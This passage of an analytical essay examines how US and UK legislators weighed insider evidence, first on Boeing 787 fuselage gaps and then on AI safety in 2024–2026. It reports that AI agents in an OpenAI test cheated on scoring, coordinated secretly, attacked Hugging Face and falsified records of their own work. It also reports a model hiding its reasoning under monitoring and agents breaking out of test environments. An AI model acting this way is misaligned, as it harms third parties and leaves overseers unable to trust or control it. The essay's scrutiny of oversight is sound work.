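Gates reported that Hart-Smith thought Salehpour was right in theory but that the gaps were too small to matter. Hart-Smith calculated how much closing a gap would stretch the skin. A simple version of the calculation treats the fuselage as a ring with a radius of about 113 inches. Moving the ring outwards by 0.11 inches stretches it by 0.11/113, or roughly one part in a thousand. By his account, barely detectable damage begins around the fasteners at that level of stretch, and the material breaks at about three times that level. Closing the largest gap in the 28 aircraft,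 0.035 inches, would stretch the skin by only about a third of the amount that starts damage.

This simple model assumes an even gap all the way round. A short gap bends the skin more sharply in one place, and Salehpour had pointed to Boeing documents that listed local bending as a risk. Hart-Smith also lacked some of Boeing's internal data. He argued that any damage would limit itself because the resin softens around an overloaded fastener, which reduces the stress. Salehpour replied through his lawyers that this was true only of a properly shimmed aircraft.

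Boeing and Salehpour also disagreed about a 0.09-inch gap that Boeing recorded in a 2013 test of higher forces. Boeing said it had created the gap deliberately, but Salehpour saw no sign of this in the documents. Even that gap was below Hart-Smith's threshold.

Hart-Smith's opinion is the best independent evidence on the public record, and it supports Boeing on safety. But Hart-Smith also believed Salehpour's claim that Boeing retaliated against him.

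### What the subcommittee did next

The subcommittee had asked for the right documents. In a letter of 19 March, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) told the FAA to provide all its records since 2018 on gaps, shims and assembly forces in the 787 and 777 fuselages. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Ron Johnson, both signed the letter. They also wrote to Boeing, which supplied a great many documents, with page numbers that run past 1.7 million.

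On 17 June the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations circulated a memorandum, *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). It mentioned Salehpour's allegations as the start of the inquiry but did not analyse his data. The memorandum dealt mainly with defective parts that Boeing had lost track of and with the company's long effort to let mechanics check their own work. Several insiders had approached the subcommittee after the inquiry opened, including Sam Mohawk, who worked with rejected parts at the 737 factory. He alleged that Boeing had moved most of the parts it was storing outdoors to hide them from FAA inspectors.

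Staff could check some of this against records. John Barnett, a former quality manager at the 787 plant in South Carolina, had complained to the FAA in 2017 about lost parts, and the agency had confirmed that 53 were missing. The memorandum also reproduced a 2021 letter from the FAA telling Boeing that the company had wrongly assigned inspections to mechanics without the right training.

Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, testified the next day. He could answer for the company's culture and its treatment of employees, but resolving the dispute about strain around fastener holes required Boeing's structural engineers and their test data.

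At a third hearing, on 25 September, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned the head of the FAA, Michael Whitaker. Its accompanying memorandum, *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), concentrated on the 737. FAA auditors at the 737 factory had watched a mechanic check a gap with a one-inch piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet. He had used it for at least three years because a six-inch ruler was awkward to use there, and he was teaching a trainee to do the same. He told the auditors that mechanics had reported lacking the right tool but nothing had changed. In a staff survey, only 47 per cent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

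Both memoranda relied on documents, interviews with insiders and FAA briefings. Neither cited any structural engineer whom the subcommittee had asked to assess the 787's joints. The subcommittee had no laboratory, but it could have hired a consultant or asked an outside expert for a review, as a newspaper had done within weeks.

### What the FAA has found

The FAA finished investigating Salehpour's claims in December 2024, according to his lawyer, Debra Katz. AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787* quoted her letter of June 2025, in which she complained that the agency had still not published its report. It does not appear to have done so since. Katz wrote that she understood from an FAA investigator that "many" of the concerns "had been substantiated". This is a lawyer's account of a conversation, and it doesn't identify the concerns. The FAA could have confirmed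 that shims were missing, or that managers had mistreated Salehpour, without concluding that the aircraft were unsafe.

An Air India 787 crashed in the same month as Katz's letter. The preliminary report raised questions about the engines' fuel cutoff switches, according to Reuters' *Amid Air India probe, US FAA, Boeing notify fuel switch locks are* (2025), so the crash is not evidence for Salehpour's claims about the fuselage.

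The FAA has since found problems with gaps and force elsewhere on the 787. In December 2025 it ordered inspections of the forward pressure bulkhead, which seals the front of the cabin, on 135 American aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) said that excessive gaps and force there could cause fatigue cracks before the normal inspections were due. In August 2026 it ordered repeated inspections of 17 aircraft for a similar fault where the wings meet the body. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) warned that undetected cracks could weaken the wing until the aircraft could no longer fly safely. According to ch-aviation, Boeing told Bloomberg that it had discovered an outdated method of measuring shims in 2019 and corrected it.

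Neither order mentions Salehpour or covers the joints he described. The orders make his general concern more credible, since the FAA now accepts that poor shimming and high force can create an unsafe condition on a 787. But both are about cracks, while the dispute over the fuselage joints was mostly about delamination in composite skin, so they don't refute Hart-Smith's calculation for those joints.

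In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for all new 787s and 737 MAXs, citing months of data on consistent quality (FAA (2026)).

### What the hearing added

The FAA's investigation began before the hearing. Katz wrote to the agency on 19 January 2024 and again on 30 January. On 1 February, seven weeks before the subcommittee's letter, the agency told her it had opened a case.

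The publicity around the hearing got Boeing to explain its tests publicly, after Salehpour and his colleagues had failed to obtain test data internally. It also brought the evidence to people who could assess it, including Hart-Smith. The FAA's confidential investigation had done neither. Newspapers deserve part of the credit, since they reported the allegations the week before Salehpour testified. The subcommittee's inquiry also gave other insiders somewhere to take their complaints. Two days before the hearing, a former 787 mechanic wrote to the subcommittee describing six years of nightmares in which the aircraft he had worked on fell out of the sky.

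A slower congressional request produced more evidence about why the FAA might miss a production fault. In 2021 and 2022, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees had asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit the agency's oversight of Boeing. The DOT Office of Inspector General published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) in October of that year. FAA inspectors had carried out more than 300 audits in three years, far more than the rules required, but they chose what to examine based largely on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. The agency kept no full list of the processes it had checked, although final assembly of the 787 alone involved more than 4,400. The inspectors had not asked for Boeing's data on where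 its 787 workers most often had to redo their work.

The inspector general opened another audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers in November 2026, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The Senate subcommittee could learn more about Salehpour's particular claims by obtaining the FAA's unpublished report, by subpoena if necessary, and asking an independent structural engineer to review it.

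## AI insiders before the US Congress, 2024 to 2026

On 17 September 2024, five months after the hearing on the Boeing 787, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside AI companies or helped govern one. Helen Toner had sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and William Saunders had done safety research there. David Evan Harris had worked for Meta and Margaret Mitchell for Google. Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Boeing hearing, chaired this one, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican.

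Some of the testimony was easy to check. Toner said the leading companies seriously intended to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and the companies' public statements confirmed it. Saunders said that OpenAI's newest model, o1, had won a gold medal in an international programming contest. But OpenAI had reported five days earlier that the model did about as well as the average contestant under the contest's limit of 50 attempts per problem, and passed the gold-medal score only when allowed 10,000.

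Saunders also made a more important factual claim, that for long periods weak security at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. OpenAI's access logs and security reviews could have settled this, but the subcommittee would have needed to obtain them and find a security engineer to read them. His forecast that artificial general intelligence could arrive in as little as three years is much harder to test. He said only that it could, so he will not have been wrong even if it does not exist by September 2027.

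In 2024 the senators had warnings but no accident to investigate. They got one in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, for example by writing and running programs. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. It had lowered the models' guardrails for the tests and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because the tests contained mistakes. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, came across one another's activity, and set up a shared message board.

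Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack started on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators did not know why so many stopped at once. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and succeeded at least once in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though always on a small scale.

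Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outsider had broken into its systems, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Early public accounts described a single agent looking for the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found hundreds of agents, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

### Six days at OpenAI

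Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. OpenAI let them onto its premises for six days in late July and August. It had planned two days but invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

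OpenAI decided what the team could examine. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during model training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The team stated that, apart from removals marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. This is reassuring about the six days' work, but not about the incidents the team never examined.

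There was also too much evidence for three people to read. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, which included the "chain of thought", the text a model writes while it works through a problem. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also knew that their data was missing some messages and actions connected with the attack.

The investigators also worried that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to worry about being invited back. David Anderson's team, which reviewed Britain's bulk surveillance powers, could ask the agencies for internal papers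 that hurt the agencies' case, and the safety board at Hanford could take sworn testimony, whereas METR could only ask for information. As Platformer pointed out, the law did not require OpenAI to make so much detail public.

Even so, the investigation gave Congress far better evidence than it had in 2024. Three outsiders had read the models' own records and published numbers that OpenAI could dispute if they were wrong.

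### Twenty-three questions

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 House colleagues wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked him to answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Casar also led a letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, about security failures there. In *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 51 House Democrats among the signatories of the two letters.

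The members chose their questions well and asked mostly for facts, including when the agents reached the internet, which models took part, and how often other models had exceeded their permissions in the past year. In question 6, they asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident. Last, they asked what OpenAI still did not know, which is a good question from a layperson because the expert has to identify the gaps.

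The members also asked OpenAI to publish the logs, which was a weaker request. Raw records of a successful hack could teach other people to repeat it, and few congressional offices could make sense of thousands of pages that METR's specialists had struggled to understand. Giving the logs privately to a committee with a qualified reader would have been safer and more useful, but these members could not require OpenAI to do so.

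OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. According to Casar (2026), it referred the members to its own conference presentation and blog post, METR's investigation, and technical reports from other companies. Two days later, Casar answered that the response was insufficient and objected that "six days of supervised access" by hand-picked investigators was no substitute for publication.

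According to the published reports cited in his letter, agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued each time. If this is right, OpenAI had two chances to stop the tests before the main incident began.

Casar listed nine matters OpenAI had not addressed. They included how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected, whether OpenAI had told any government agency, and what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took. The first eight were mainly questions of fact, and the ninth asked for a commitment about the future. A congressional lawyer could have understood most of the answers, but OpenAI had the records and did not have to hand them over to the members.

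Anthropic did no better in Casar's view. He complained in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that the company had not fully answered most of the questions put to it. One question was how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits.

Casar and 18 other Democrats had also asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to schedule hearings at which AI executives would testify under oath, according to Common Dreams. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that only Johnson could arrange this. The chair of a relevant committee could technically have called the executives too, but every House chair belonged to Johnson's party.

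### Hawley's inquiry

Hawley had more power than Casar because he belonged to the majority and chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On 10 September he opened an investigation of OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he asked Altman to answer 16 questions by 1 October and to provide a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. He called the company's conduct "reckless" because its staff had not taken more drastic action once they knew what the agents were doing.

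Two Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI in the same week. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about the risks of its models. Richard Blumenthal wrote about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI had described the model as "less monitorable" and reported signs that the model hid its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. Blumenthal drew on the company's disclosures and the work of outside researchers, which gave his letter a firmer basis than his staff could have built alone.

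In ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It had, but Hawley had already read the report and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details.

The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, a day before OpenAI's answers were due. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said it had received the invitation the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Altman was in San Francisco for the company's developer conference the day before the hearing. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings leave no sworn record. An OpenAI engineer who had worked on the incident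 would probably have been a better witness than Altman.

Altman was invited, not subpoenaed, so he broke no rule by staying away. The chair of the parent committee of Hawley's subcommittee could have subpoenaed him without Democratic consent.

### Five witnesses, none of them from OpenAI's test team

The witnesses on Hawley's panel were experts but had little first-hand knowledge of the incident. Chris Painter is METR's president, but he was not one of the three people who worked at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Daniel Kokotajlo, the only former OpenAI employee among the witnesses, had left in 2024. Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette works for Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems.

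In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done. He gave them METR's main figures for the message board and the attack. OpenAI's logs could confirm these factual claims.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported Painter as saying that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas METR's own investigators had written "tens of thousands". The total affects how common the behaviour looks, since 1,200 agents joining the message board would be 12 per cent of 10,000 but 3 per cent of 40,000. The two figures may count different groups of agents. OpenAI's launch records would resolve the discrepancy, and a senator could have asked Painter about it without knowing anything about machine learning.

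Painter also said that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious project, in which the agents spent days trying to cheat on the tests and conceal it. This claim goes a little beyond the logs. People can read the agents' messages, but deciding what hundreds of agents were mainly trying to do requires interpreting a huge amount of text. METR's investigators were the best placed to make that judgement, and they hedged it, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scoring.

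Gaudette described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had guided the attacker towards the network that controls the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. The utility's records could confirm all of this. Gaudette's broader claim, that AI was making old attacks on industrial systems quicker and easier rather than producing new ones, is a technical judgement. It is fairly reassuring by the standards of the hearing, because it means that ordinary precautions still work.

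Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He explained that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than the answer suggests. Some text from one model was hard to read, but METR's team had just drawn detailed conclusions from the written reasoning of about 1,300 agent runs, so chains of thought were still useful evidence in summer 2026. The companies and their critics seem to agree that they are getting worse, though how quickly is a technical judgement.

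Kokotajlo's speech mixed all the kinds of claim. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that recent estimates put about half of their computing power into AI research and development. Company records could settle both claims. He also said that the models in the July incident had "apparently" received some training to behave well and had scored reasonably on tests of whether they did. This may be the day's most important factual claim. If the models had passed their safety tests and then attacked another company, Congress could not put much trust in such tests. But Kokotajlo had this information second-hand, and OpenAI's test results would show how good the scores were and what the tests measured.

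He judged that the science of controlling AI agents is immature, "more like psychology than engineering", and that tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how models behave in new situations, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A committee could ask other specialists to challenge both technical judgements, but nobody on the panel had the job of arguing that today's tests work reasonably well.

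Kokotajlo estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn said that fully automated AI researchers could exist within two years. A committee can test such estimates better by asking a forecaster for a series of earlier predictions and checking how many came true than by waiting to see what happens. It can also ask for predictions about the next six months. Kokotajlo offered one measurable test. If the companies really slow down, as their leaders have said they should, their progress towards automating research will visibly slow too.

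He also had a fair objection to the limits on METR's investigation. He compared it to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

### What the senators argued about

The senators argued about policy and mostly did not challenge the account of what happened in July. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, worried that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught between that risk and the risk of moving too fast. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

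Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their agents do, and was preparing a bill. Ohm told him that laws on negligence and defective products might already cover some cases, but that criminal laws on hacking usually require proof of intent, which is hard to provide when no person decided to attack. He recommended strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for cases such as physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senators are much better equipped to judge this legal advice than claims about chains of thought.

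Liability would also spare Congress from deciding whose forecast is right. Courts would examine each case after the harm, and could hear expert witnesses from both sides and demand documents. The day before the hearing, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the incident broke the state's computer access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain records that the House Democrats could not. But a court that acts after the harm is of little use against the kind of catastrophe Kokotajlo described.

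### Jacob Coxon and the New York City Council

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic added to the pressure on Congress. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. ABC News reported that lawmakers seemed to be responding to his concerns. Hawley's letter, two days after the announcement, cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

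Coxon gave up a job to make his claim, so he probably believes it. A committee could test parts of the claim by asking how many people and how much computing power each company gives to safety work, how often managers have overruled safety staff to meet a release date, and whether either company has delayed a product even though the delay hurt its business. The answers would be much better evidence than one resignation letter compared with one press statement, though they would not prove what executives care about.

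The 10 per cent estimates, by contrast, are forecasts of something that has never happened, so there is no past rate to compare them with. The three researchers also work for the same company, so their numbers are probably not independent. A senator can still reasonably take them seriously. If people who build a technology put the chance of disaster anywhere near that high, a proper investigation is worth paying for, even if the true figure is far lower.

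The New York City Council held a hearing on the subject on October 5, and members of the House of Commons heard from insiders in London the same month. The council's committees can take sworn testimony and demand documents, but only on the city's own affairs, so they are badly placed to find out what happens in an AI laboratory in California. They could do more with evidence like Gaudette's, by asking whether the city's water system and hospitals have changed their default passwords.

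### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

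Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, added that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Greenblatt was one of METR's three investigators, so Korbak had a legitimate reason to talk to him. But a company may reasonably want a lasting record of what its staff tell an outside investigator. The setting may also have deleted the best evidence for or against a leak.

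The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's internal safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the policies were clear. Dated copies of the policies would show who is right, and reading them would take no technical knowledge.

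Their other explanations can also be checked. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies and had kept senior managers informed. Wang said her access to an executive's email was authorised for recruiting and that she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. She said she accidentally opened a sensitive message because the IT department had not acted on her request, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. If her account is accurate, OpenAI's records should contain her request and her report. All three denied being the source of a press article about new kinds of model that would be harder to monitor.

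Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether that was the motive. OpenAI had let Korbak work with METR for weeks and had published the results, which counts against its simply wanting to hide the incident. But it dismissed METR's main contact within about six weeks of a report that embarrassed the company, and it has not publicly explained what he did wrong.

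Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Korbak and others feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. They urged OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Congress has a direct interest in that promise because it relied on METR for most of what it knew about what happened in July.

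### The letter of 29 October

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" who had shared information with an outside safety group. The researchers' own account is somewhat different. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders and were doing their jobs, not exposing wrongdoing. The members were right to ask what the three had shared and with whom before deciding whether they were whistleblowers.

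According to Constantin, the members also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives had reportedly answered that the tests needed to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members added that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the warnings.

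Question 6 covered exactly this, so if the newspaper is right, OpenAI had relevant information and left it out of its answer. The omission may not have been deliberate. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known of the warnings, or may have thought that a complaint about monitoring was not a warning of a breakout. One could find out by asking who prepared the answer and what they searched.

The members were also slow to notice the gap. When Casar listed the unanswered questions on 2 September, he did not include the one about warnings. That question became prominent only after two employees' complaints reached a newspaper. The House investigators of the 737 MAX likewise needed an insider to give them Boeing's internal survey.

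The warnings have held up fairly well. The employees said that monitoring during tests was inadequate, and hundreds of agents then attacked another company for more than a day. At the end of October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on records of the incident. Because OpenAI built these monitors after the incident, the result is weak evidence about how they would perform in the next one. But it does suggest that better monitoring was possible in July, as the two employees had argued.

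The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. The members also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight exists. No reply appears to be public, though OpenAI may have answered the members privately.

### What members without a subpoena can do

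Casar's letters came from individual members, not a committee, so he could not punish anyone for failing to reply. The federal law against false statements covers investigations that a committee has authorised, and probably does not apply to incomplete replies to letters like these.

Casar relied mainly on publicity, and it worked to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the August letters, and his office published the replies beside his objections, so anyone could compare the questions with the answers. When the report about the employees' warnings appeared, the omission in the August reply was easy to see because the reply was already public.

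Members of the minority can also try to win over a few members of the majority. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, where any member can propose a subpoena during a meeting. In July 2025, an Oversight subcommittee voted 8 to 2, with several Republicans in favour, to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat who signed the August letter to OpenAI, had proposed the motion. Hawley's inquiry suggests that some Republicans would support a similar demand for OpenAI's records.

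Finally, the members' staff can talk to anyone who is willing. The three dismissed researchers could explain which OpenAI records to ask for, and METR could say whether it has received the access Altman promised. Both have reasons to be careful, because the researchers probably still owe OpenAI confidentiality and METR needs the company's goodwill for its next investigation. A "friendly subpoena" would give them legal cover to speak, but this too requires the majority's consent.

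## AI insiders before the House of Commons, October and November 2026

Hawley's hearing on the Hugging Face incident had no witness from OpenAI. Thirteen days later, on 13 October 2026, a committee of the House of Commons questioned former employees of AI companies and, later the same afternoon, representatives of four companies, including OpenAI.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scrutinises the government department of the same name. Labour MPs hold seven of its 11 seats, and one of them, Liam Byrne, chairs it. The government already accepted that AI agents had misbehaved over the summer, so the committee did not have to establish this. On 7 September, the minister for AI told the Commons that agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security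 Institute (AISI) had all reported such incidents. AISI tests frontier models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers.

Other MPs were already asking whether that arrangement was good enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, put the question to Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

### Three panels in one afternoon

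The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's agenda, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), gave each panel an hour. At two o'clock MPs heard from Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both former OpenAI researchers, and two other AI researchers, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Kokotajlo had just testified in Washington. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta followed at three. Henry de Zoete, a director of AISI, appeared at four with two senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

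This was a good order for testing a claim. The companies had to respond soon after the allegations, and AISI, which has tested some of their models, could then comment on both sides. But the former employees had no scheduled chance to reply to the companies, and four witnesses sharing an hour get only about 15 minutes each.

The companies mostly sent policy executives. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent their head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta sent a vice-president for global policy. These executives can explain what their company thinks of a proposed law, but they may not know what a particular safety test found. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, also sits in the House of Lords, so the committee could not have ordered him to attend.

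The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's planned questions suited these witnesses fairly well. Three weeks before the session, its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) suggested asking whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. These questions were about a company's position on a rule, whereas House Democrats had asked OpenAI mainly for facts, such as when its agents first reached the internet.

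In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Jacob Coxon had been invited to give evidence to Parliament. His name was not on the agenda.

### What the former employees claimed

Kokotajlo told the MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. He also said he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words" in public, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous.

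The allegation about blocked research is a claim of fact. Kokotajlo could name the papers, and OpenAI's drafts and emails should show who stopped them and why. A company can have honest reasons not to publish, such as weak results or commercial secrets, so the emails would be better evidence than the fact that a paper never appeared. Both men left OpenAI in 2024, so their evidence is getting old, and Adler acknowledged that the company's culture may have changed since.

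Adler argued that what people call the technology does not affect whether it is dangerous. He is right, but this limits his own evidence, because a company that avoids the word "dangerous" may be hiding something from the public, or its managers may sincerely think the word is wrong.

Kokotajlo's claim about control is a technical judgement, and AISI was the obvious body to assess it. Almost seven weeks later, AISI partly agreed with him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This is a weaker claim than saying the methods will fail, a distinction the safety board at Hanford also drew about the mixing vessels.

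### A five per cent chance that an AI is plotting

Koopman reported that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at five per cent.

A committee could check whether the employee said this by asking the employee, or by asking Anthropic, whose representative testified an hour later. It would also need to know which model the employee meant, when the employee said it, and what evidence the number was based on. The five per cent figure could come from months of studying a model's behaviour or from an offhand guess.

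The number is much harder to check, because a plotting model would have a reason to behave well during tests. Suppose the chance that a model is plotting really is five per cent. Suppose an honest model passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time, and a plotting one passes 80 per cent of the time because it usually recognises the test. If the model passes, the chance that it is plotting falls only to about four per cent. So even if Anthropic had answered with clean test results, MPs would have learned little unless they knew how well the tests catch a model that is trying to hide something.

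The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its account of the session the next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It wrote that it had put the former employees' evidence to the companies "immediately", but it did not report the companies' replies or mention the estimate. In his summary, which was about policy, Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules, and said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. Both complaints could be justified even if all of the former employees' technical claims were wrong.

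### The report of 18 November

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), four weeks after the session and published it on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and made recommendations on each.

The committee clearly adopted one of the insiders' claims when it wrote that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". It cited answers to five of the first 23 questions in its inquiry, which opened on 13 October with the former employees, so those answers are almost certainly theirs. The day before they testified, Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagreed about what the risks are and how likely they are. The committee could reasonably side with the insiders, but four people from one side of an argument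 are weak support for such an unqualified statement. A little further on, the committee wrote more cautiously that the risks "may outpace" efforts to understand and reduce them.

The committee also cited a speech by the head of MI5 as evidence of the danger that criminals or terrorists might misuse AI. As evidence for loss of control, it cited recent incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are better evidence than anyone's opinion, since the organisations that ran the agents had reported many of them. The report's summary doesn't estimate the chance of disaster, which was sensible because the committee had no way to defend an estimate.

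Several of the gaps concern what happens before a model is released. The British government has no legal right to examine a new model and no power to stop its release. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety first, and nobody independent has to verify a company's statement that its model is safe. The committee wanted targeted laws for known risks and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

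If Parliament makes developers prove that a model is safe, MPs will no longer have to decide whether a former employee is right that it is dangerous. Aircraft makers already work under such a rule, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows why the rule also needs independent verification. Boeing submitted evidence to the regulator but apparently left out the ten-second simulator result.

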